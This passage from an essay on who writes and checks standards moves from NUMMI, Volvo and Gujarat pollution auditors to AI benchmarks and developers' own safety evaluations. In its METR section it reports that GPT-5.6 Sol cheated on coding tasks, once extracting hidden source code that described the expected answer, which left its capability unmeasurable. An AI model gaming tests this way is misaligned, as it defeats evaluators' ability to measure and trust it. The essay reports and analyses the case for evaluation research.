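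Adler's evidence shows that many workers preferred this system to GM's. It is weaker evidence that the pace was reasonable, because the old plant was easy to improve on and few other jobs nearby paid as well. Adler acknowledged that slow sales had also kept the plant from being tested hard. Silva thought the real test would come when demand rose and managers had to choose between raising output and limiting workers' fatigue.

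### When the standard hurt people

In August 1992 NUMMI began building its 1993 model, and injuries from strain and awkward postures rose sharply. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) found that the plant's safety record had been mediocre even before this. For most of the period from 1988 to 1992, it recorded 30 to 45 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 workers, compared with an average of about 35 in 1992 for car plants of its size. NUMMI probably reported its cases more fully than most plants, but its injury and illness rate had not improved, while its quality and productivity had.

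Workers had helped design the jobs on the new line. The planning team included 32 team leaders, who drafted the instructions for each workstation. Some of them had studied the same car at Takaoka. But the team leaders had little or no training in ergonomics, the study of how to fit work to the body, and little access to anyone with that training. NUMMI had nine safety staff for 3,700 workers, while Toyota's Kentucky plant had about 24 for 6,000. Workers know where a job hurts but may not recognise a movement that will injure them after thousands of repetitions.

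In January 1993 California's workplace safety agency issued two "serious" citations against NUMMI. The agency found that the company had not adequately evaluated the hazards when it planned the new model, and that many were predictable "from first principles". NUMMI appealed. A year later the agency settled the case with an order that required more monitoring, training and staff. The union's 1994 contract then created a union ergonomics representative and a procedure for resolving health and safety problems.

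According to Adler and colleagues, the surge in injuries and the state's citations prompted these changes. The workers' part in writing the methods had not been enough to secure them. The union could not strike over health and safety between contracts, and it had neglected the problem. It had one health and safety representative for the plant, and its newspaper mentioned ergonomics only four times between March 1986 and October 1992.

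As part of its response, NUMMI also made job rotation company policy. Rotating between jobs spreads the strain over different muscles, and until then the teams had chosen how often to do it. Many had stopped, some because injured workers could not do every job and others because older workers held on to the easier ones.

Satisfaction in the company's survey stayed at about 90% in 1993 while injuries surged, so the survey is weak evidence of whether the work standards were safe.

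### Volvo's alternative at Uddevalla

At Volvo's plant in Uddevalla, Sweden, about 40 small teams worked in parallel, each building complete cars without an assembly line. A worker's cycle lasted 1.5 to 3.5 hours, which gave people far more control over their pace from minute to minute than workers had at NUMMI. A NUMMI worker who was busy for 57 seconds in every 60 had three seconds to recover from a dropped bolt, while the same 5% margin on a two-hour cycle is six minutes.

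Adler and Robert Cole argued in 1993 that this freedom made Uddevalla less efficient. The plant needed 40 hours of labour per car, compared with 21 at NUMMI. They thought individual workers at Uddevalla learned a great deal, but the plant had no good way to pass an improvement from one team to another. At NUMMI, improvements spread automatically because they became part of the written standards everyone followed. Adler and Cole described Volvo's approach of leaving teams to work out their own procedures as closer to "abandonment than empowerment".

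Berggren objected that the cars were different, that Volvo's parts fitted less precisely and that Uddevalla was running at half its capacity. The adjustments in Krafcik's comparison took 14 hours off the figure for the old Fremont plant, which suggests how much such differences can matter. Berggren also pointed out that Uddevalla's assembly time fell by an average of about an hour per car every month between autumn 1990 and November 1992, or some 25 hours in all. New plants usually improve quickly, so this doesn't prove that Uddevalla would have caught up, but it does show that the plant could become more efficient.

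Some of that improvement came after Volvo moved closer to NUMMI's approach. In 1992 a new plant manager set demanding targets, had engineers spend half their time working in the assembly teams, and began a plant-wide programme to find and spread the best methods. This suggests that teams can share standards without dividing the work into one-minute jobs.

Berggren also doubted that workers' suggestions mattered as much to productivity as Adler implied. Managers at a Mitsubishi plant in Japan credited easier-to-build designs with 50% of its productivity gains in the 1980s, automation with 30% and shop-floor improvements with only 20%. Specialist teams of selected workers made most of the shop-floor improvements. But Borton, who managed NUMMI's stamping department, told Adler that output on his best line had risen from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years, and that over 90% of the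 increase came from training and workers' suggestions. Both sets of figures are managers' estimates, and they cover different kinds of work.

Volvo closed Uddevalla in May 1993 because it had more factories than its sales could support. Its managers said the plant had not failed competitively.

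## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Bedaux's critics suspected that his engineers favoured the employers who hired them, but nobody could compare their figures with those of engineers chosen and paid by a neutral body. Four economists made a similar comparison among private auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported that auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the pollution standard under a new system in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

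### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside body. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, describes the case in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Regulations had already set the limits. A boiler chimney, for example, could emit no more than 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre.

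The system required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants in the study that stayed under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The board considered the audits so unreliable that it gave them little more than a formal review.

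### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one.

Plants under the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

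Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The auditors knew these "backchecks" could happen, but the visits were unannounced.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks and scaled the differences to combine results for different pollutants. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

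To compare the two systems, the researchers ran backchecks at plants in both groups near the end of the second year. They had not warned the auditors at old-system plants that their work might be checked. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

### How often auditors passed a dirty plant

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, a range that let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the backcheck readings were in that range.

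The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the backchecks did not. If honest auditors had found that cluster because plants were spending only enough on pollution control to comply, the backchecks would have shown it too.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: backchecks within the limit | 56% | 62% |
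| Difference, a measure of false passes | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulates: auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: backchecks at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still placed far more particulate readings just below the limit than the backchecks did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors. The same firms reported more accurately when they had reason to, which suggests that lack of skill was not the main problem under the old system.

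Plants knew in advance when the auditor would come, so a plant could have run its filters properly that day and switched them off before the backcheck, making an honest auditor's report look false. Plants under both systems knew the dates, but those under the new system had more reason to do this because they could no longer count on a lenient report. If anything, advance notice would have made the new system look less effective than it was.

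### What happened to emissions

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. But most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

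The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, apparently because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. The limit the board enforced with its harshest penalties was thus much looser than the legal one, and better audits did not change that.

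A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in emissions. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. The cost figure included the pollution-control equipment that plants installed but not the cost of running it.

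### Payment was only one part of the change

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. An auditor on a higher fee could pocket the extra money if nobody checked the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, central payment would not stop them from picking lenient ones, and an auditor occasionally caught by a backcheck might still profit from a reputation for leniency.

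These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. A common fund might achieve much less without the other changes. This also matters for the proposals for funding AI auditors discussed later.

The accuracy payments started a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence on their separate effect. Reported pollution at new-system plants had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the payments began. This suggests the payments made auditors more truthful. However, all the new-system plants moved to the payments at once, so something else that happened then could have contributed. More tentatively, auditors at old-system plants became more accurate after a recent backcheck at one of their clients, which suggests the risk of being checked mattered too.

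The accuracy results also leave out plants that filed no audit, which made up between 26% and 36% of each group in each year. And two years may be too short to show how people would adapt. Duflo and colleagues warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

The experiment is stronger evidence about who should apply a standard than about who should write one. Auditors had to measure what came out of a chimney or a drain, and a second team could measure it again at the same place. Nobody can check the normal pace in a time study that way, so someone would still have to decide what pace is normal, even if a neutral fund paid the engineer.

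The experiment also did not test whether the pollution limits were right. If a limit is too loose to protect the people living downstream, honest auditing does not make it strict enough.

### Gujarat adopts part of the reform

The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, did not approve them until 2015. From March of that year, according to J-PAL, software assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials could choose the assignments. Plants now paid a fixed amount for the audit.

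The board left out the backchecks. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending academic auditors to repeat the readings. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought the reason might be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

Staffing was a problem. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts, leaving 505. By 2020 the board had nearly 31,000 industrial plants to supervise. These figures come from *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national government's auditor.

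CAG also examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries and other industrial plants. Only six calculated the total air pollution the plant released, and five of those got it wrong because the auditors had not converted the units of measurement. Some readings did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The public could not see the reports, so people living near a plant had no way to question them.

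The state government replied that the law limited concentrations of pollutants, not total amounts. This reasonably answers the complaint about missing totals but does not explain the conflicting readings. CAG did not compare these audits with audits under the old system, so it did not establish whether the reform improved auditing, but its findings show that random assignment and a fixed fee were not enough to make the reports reliable.

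Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme, but by 2019 neither had changed its rules. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for certified environmental auditors, which provide for assigning them at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme's success will depend partly on the auditors' independence and adequate funding.

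### Random assignment in Italian towns

A much larger reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors could pick them before the reform. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government decided to assign auditors at random instead. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

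Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1% or less. Towns with randomly assigned auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%. They collected over 20% more from the local property tax, apparently by pursuing owners who had been avoiding it, and did not cut spending.

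Part of the improvement in small towns came from new auditors entering the system. But larger towns, which had to take experienced auditors, also improved. The effect was greater where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still get a second. This fits the suspicion that outsiders go easy on clients who can rehire them, although Vannutelli called this evidence only suggestive.

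The Italian study measured town finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and used the national government's goals as the standard for judging them. A resident who had to pay more property tax might have judged the results differently. Besides changing how auditors were selected, the reform barred their immediate reappointment and set minimum experience requirements for larger towns.

In a later version of the study, Vannutelli found that the gains were also larger where auditors had more expertise. A lottery can therefore have a drawback if it replaces a well-informed auditor with an independent one who knows less. In December 2019, large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

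### When the auditor has to use judgement

Carbon offsets are harder to audit than chimney emissions. A company buys an offset to pay for a cut in emissions somewhere else, such as by protecting a forest, and an outside auditor checks the size of the cut. The auditor has to estimate how much of the forest would have been felled without the project, which nobody can measure.

In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) wrote that most closely scrutinized carbon offset projects greatly exaggerated their benefits. As in Gujarat's old system, the auditors work for the projects they check. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025).

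Verra, the largest offset registry, objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked 95 of its 2,485 projects that they already knew to be overstated. That is a good reason not to treat the 95 as typical. The research also did not test changing who hires the auditors, so it cannot show how much that would help.

Having the registry pay the auditors would not necessarily make them independent. According to Mongabay, Verra collects more in fees when a project registers more credits, so it too gains from a generous audit. In Gujarat, the researchers who ran the central fund had no financial interest in whether a plant passed.

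## AI capability scores and who fixes the test conditions

In Gujarat, a second team could go back to the same chimney and check the auditor's reading. Anyone with access to an AI model can also repeat a benchmark, but the two scores are comparable only if both testers used the same tasks, number of attempts, scoring rule and harness, the software around the model that controls its tools and memory. Different people often set these conditions.

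The number of attempts a model gets can change its score, even if the other test conditions stay the same. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. It solved eight in at least one run, so a tester who allows two attempts can report 17%.

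Epoch AI has also warned that differences in set-up make it hard to compare scores on the same benchmark. It found that the largest source of error was faults in the online services testers use to access a model.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that writes the games, tested GPT-6 Astra on them in September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

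The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model must select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long history instead of cutting off the beginning, which is called "compaction". The Standard score therefore compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures what Astra can do with its developer's memory features.

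The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning per move did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had made the case for its own settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and sells them with these features, so it thinks a test without them gives little information about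 real use.

ARC Prize replies that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It had earlier objected that a custom harness measures the intelligence of the people who built it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

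That result is a good reason to forbid harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker objection to OpenAI's settings, which the company already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Testing every model with the same harness can also favour one company's model, just as using the same prompt can. But if each company brings its own harness, readers can't tell from the score how much of the result is due to the model. That matters to researchers comparing models, though it may not matter to a customer choosing a product.

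ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and its testing policy defines the two conditions, but readers can still mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was large either way, but part of the gain in the popular comparison came from the harness rather than the model.

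Scores also depend on the scoring rule. ARC Prize scores players on whether they finish a game and how many actions they take compared with human players. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

The ARC Prize foundation is an outside expert, but it has accepted donations from AI companies. It says this money does not influence its testing. It publishes its code and both sets of results, so other people can check part of that claim.

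### What to do with a model that cheats

In June 2026 the testing organisation METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 coding tasks.

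METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts and calculated the result three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
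| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same recorded attempts but treat cheating differently, much as two time-study engineers can set different standards from one stopwatch reading. METR normally counts cheating as failure because the model did not do the work, but this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate a model, since finding a hidden answer does not show that it could write the program. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

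METR, the outside tester, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own test had failed, METR based that judgement partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR understood that the review was only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

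### Faulty tasks in the SWE-bench tests

A clear scoring rule does not help much if the tasks are wrong. SWE-bench, which outside researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs from 12 open-source projects. The model is given the bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. It passes if the repaired code meets hidden tests that the projects' programmers wrote to check their own repairs.

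OpenAI found that some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. Another bug report described only one of the three bugs that its tests checked for.

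About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which introduced the setting the tests required. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, which means they had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

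SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

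If 30% of the tasks were broken, the rest can account for at most 70 points of the best model's 80.3% score, so it must also have passed many broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

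OpenAI has a commercial interest in these audits. Its review of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems its own model had failed, so it was more likely to find tests that made models look too weak than tests that let bad fixes through. But the company also disclosed that its own model had seen some answers, and admitted recommending a faulty replacement. It also had the advantage of access to many attempts by its own models, including 64 runs of o3 on each audited problem.

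Repeating a benchmark would not necessarily have exposed these faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes checking its SWE-bench Pro set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A match like this can show that two testers ran the test in the same way, but a broken task will give both of them the same wrong result.

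### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of original problems written by expert mathematicians and paid for by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them all and had access to the solutions, except those for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

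Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received before OpenAI announced o3, the model that then set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. A contractor on the project wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contractors expected the questions to stay private and only Epoch to run the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

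Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he said in a comment quoted by The Decoder that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problems. This is a weakness because a company that knows the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. For the hardest level, Tier 4, Epoch later withheld 20 of the 48 problems it used, along with their solutions.

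Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the original FrontierMath problems, and the answers were concealed, but many of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. When it released the new version in June, it put the share of original problems with errors at 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

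Epoch also sets the conditions for its own tests. A model may run Python programs, but each must finish within 30 seconds. The whole attempt ends after a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A model that would have found the answer later gets no points. Other testers could reasonably choose a different limit, but they should not compare their scores with Epoch's without mentioning the difference.

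### How rival computer makers agreed on a test

Computer makers had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when each wanted to claim the fastest system for processing large numbers of small transactions, such as cash-machine withdrawals. According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), a history written for the industry's benchmark council, the makers first used a test called TP1, which inflated results by leaving out the network and the time users spent thinking.

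In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray published a stricter test called DebitCredit. It required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second and counted the full cost of the system, including five years' maintenance. According to the TPC, Gray wrote most of the paper but credited it to a group of "academics, vendors, and users". Industry experts praised the test, but companies often deleted the requirements that slowed their machines and published the results.

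The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out 15 months later. The companies loosened Gray's time limit, requiring only 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds. But they added tests of whether the system handled transactions reliably and required every company to publish a full report on how it got its result.

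Commercial interests also influenced the next benchmark, TPC-B, which again left out the network and the users. Companies that sold servers and database software wanted it because it resembled what their customers bought. Opponents warned that it would produce artificially high speeds and low costs, but the council published it in 1990.

The arguments continued after the tests were written, as rival companies began to complain about one another's results. In response, the council set up a board to investigate challenges and had its members vote on the findings. The council could remove a result from the official list. In 1991 it also adopted rules on advertising, and it sometimes fined companies for serious violations.

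A harder case came in 1993, when a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software only to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley thought Oracle had some justification. The council never ruled on the accusation but banned "benchmark specials", features meant mainly to improve a test result without helping real customers. Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994 rather than test the option against the new rule.

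The council also decided in late 1993 that a certified auditor must approve each result before a company could publish it. Shanley considered this very effective, though this is the council's own account. Auditing did not ensure that every improvement was real. The top TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions a second to 3,692, partly because companies had learned from one another how to run the test well.

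The rivals had a strong reason to check each other's results, since one company's inflated score could take a sale from another. They had less reason to object to a rule that made all of their products look better. Their customers could read the published reports but had no vote on the tests.

### Shared test methods for AI companies

A 2026 proposal would have AI companies agree on common methods for running public benchmarks and publish a joint report on their current and older models until outside organisations were ready to run the tests. Companies now run the same benchmark in different ways. OpenAI, for example, reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 problems, while Anthropic used all 500 in its recent tests. Anthropic averaged its scores over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7.

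The plan resembles the computer makers' first agreement, but it lacks their later procedures for challenging results and certifying auditors. AI companies could borrow the ban on benchmark specials to settle disputes over harnesses. Under that rule, OpenAI could use compaction on ARC-AGI-3 because its customers use it too, but nobody could use a harness written for one of the games. A judge would still have to decide some cases, such as the complaint that ordinary customers would not want an option Oracle sold to everyone.

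The most practical objection is that negotiation takes too long. Epoch AI's researchers said in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models reach the top of most benchmarks within months. The computer makers spent 15 months on their first test, almost twice as long as the best SWE-bench Pro score took to rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. AI companies could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on general rules for every new benchmark, such as how many trials to average and what to disclose about the harness.

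Epoch AI compared scores that companies had reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results and found no significant differences for the top models it tested. This counts against a general suspicion that companies inflate their scores. But testers have fewer choices to make about tools and memory in a question-and-answer test than in a long coding task or a game, and Epoch looked only at a selected group of models.

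Secrecy would also make an agreement harder to enforce than it was for the computer makers. The computer makers could publish the whole test because a customer's database still had to do the work, even if everyone knew the test in advance. If AI companies publish their questions and answers, future models may learn them in training. The companies can still disclose the harness, the number of trials and the scoring rule, but someone outside the companies would have to check the private questions. That person would need enough expertise to find the kinds of errors that mathematicians missed in FrontierMath, and would have to keep the answers secret from every company taking the test, including any that paid for it.

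## Safety tests that AI developers run on their own models

AI companies also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer usually chooses these tests, sets the pass mark and decides how to respond to the result, whereas outsiders wrote the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3.

### From framework to system card

A developer first publishes a safety framework that sets out its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it says it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual next steps at its member companies. An internal team tests whether a new model crosses a threshold. If it does, the team adds safeguards, tests those too, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer then publishes its results and reasons in a system card, a report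 that accompanies the model's release and can run to 200 pages.

Most thresholds are descriptions in words, so someone has to decide which tests count as evidence that a model fits them, and the developer makes that decision too.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated it as having reached the CB-1 threshold (for "chemical and biological") but not the higher CB-2 threshold.

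Anthropic wrote the definitions of both CB-1 and CB-2 capabilities. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it. A model has CB-2 capabilities if a well-funded team working on a new kind of weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

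Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. This conclusion therefore depends on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the main evidence.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Outsiders involved | Result |
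|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop them | 0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote them | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | SecureBio wrote the test | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 viruses |
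| Expert panels | Biologists and chemists | Biologists' median score was 2 out of 4 |
| Planning exercise | Frontier Design Group ran it with Anthropic | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |

The first two results passed the marks Anthropic had set and supported the CB-1 decision. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it chose the cautious answer.

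The CB-2 decision relied more on personal judgement. Experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help, then scored how much it had helped, from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). No expert gave a 4. Reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas, made scale errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses.

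Scores on this scale depend on who gives them, a weakness it shares with rating in a time study. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of panel can affect the result as much as the model does.

The planning exercise is the strongest evidence on the other side. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. The best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This conclusion is close to the wording of CB-2. But the specialists still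 noticed technical problems that the model missed, and writing a plan to protect a crop is very different from building a working weapon.

Anthropic also used a genetic design problem from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had already given it to 57 people. Those people had instructions to spend no more than two to three hours on it, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of software tools and an allowance of a million tokens. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score, so the test could understate what a well-funded team would get from it.

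Few people could object before the release. Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of its policy through an internal procedure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers, but METR looked only at AI research and did not check the model against any threshold. Everyone else had to wait for the system card and base any objections on what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

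Comparing each model with the last can also miss a large gain that builds up from several modest ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted such comparisons for an earlier model but complained that models had reached the top of Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was now "going on vibes".

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 but still released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, so the decision had less effect than it might have.

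### When the author changes the standard

A developer can rewrite its safety framework alone, whereas a union and an employer must agree to change a contract. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued eight versions by the end of May 2026.

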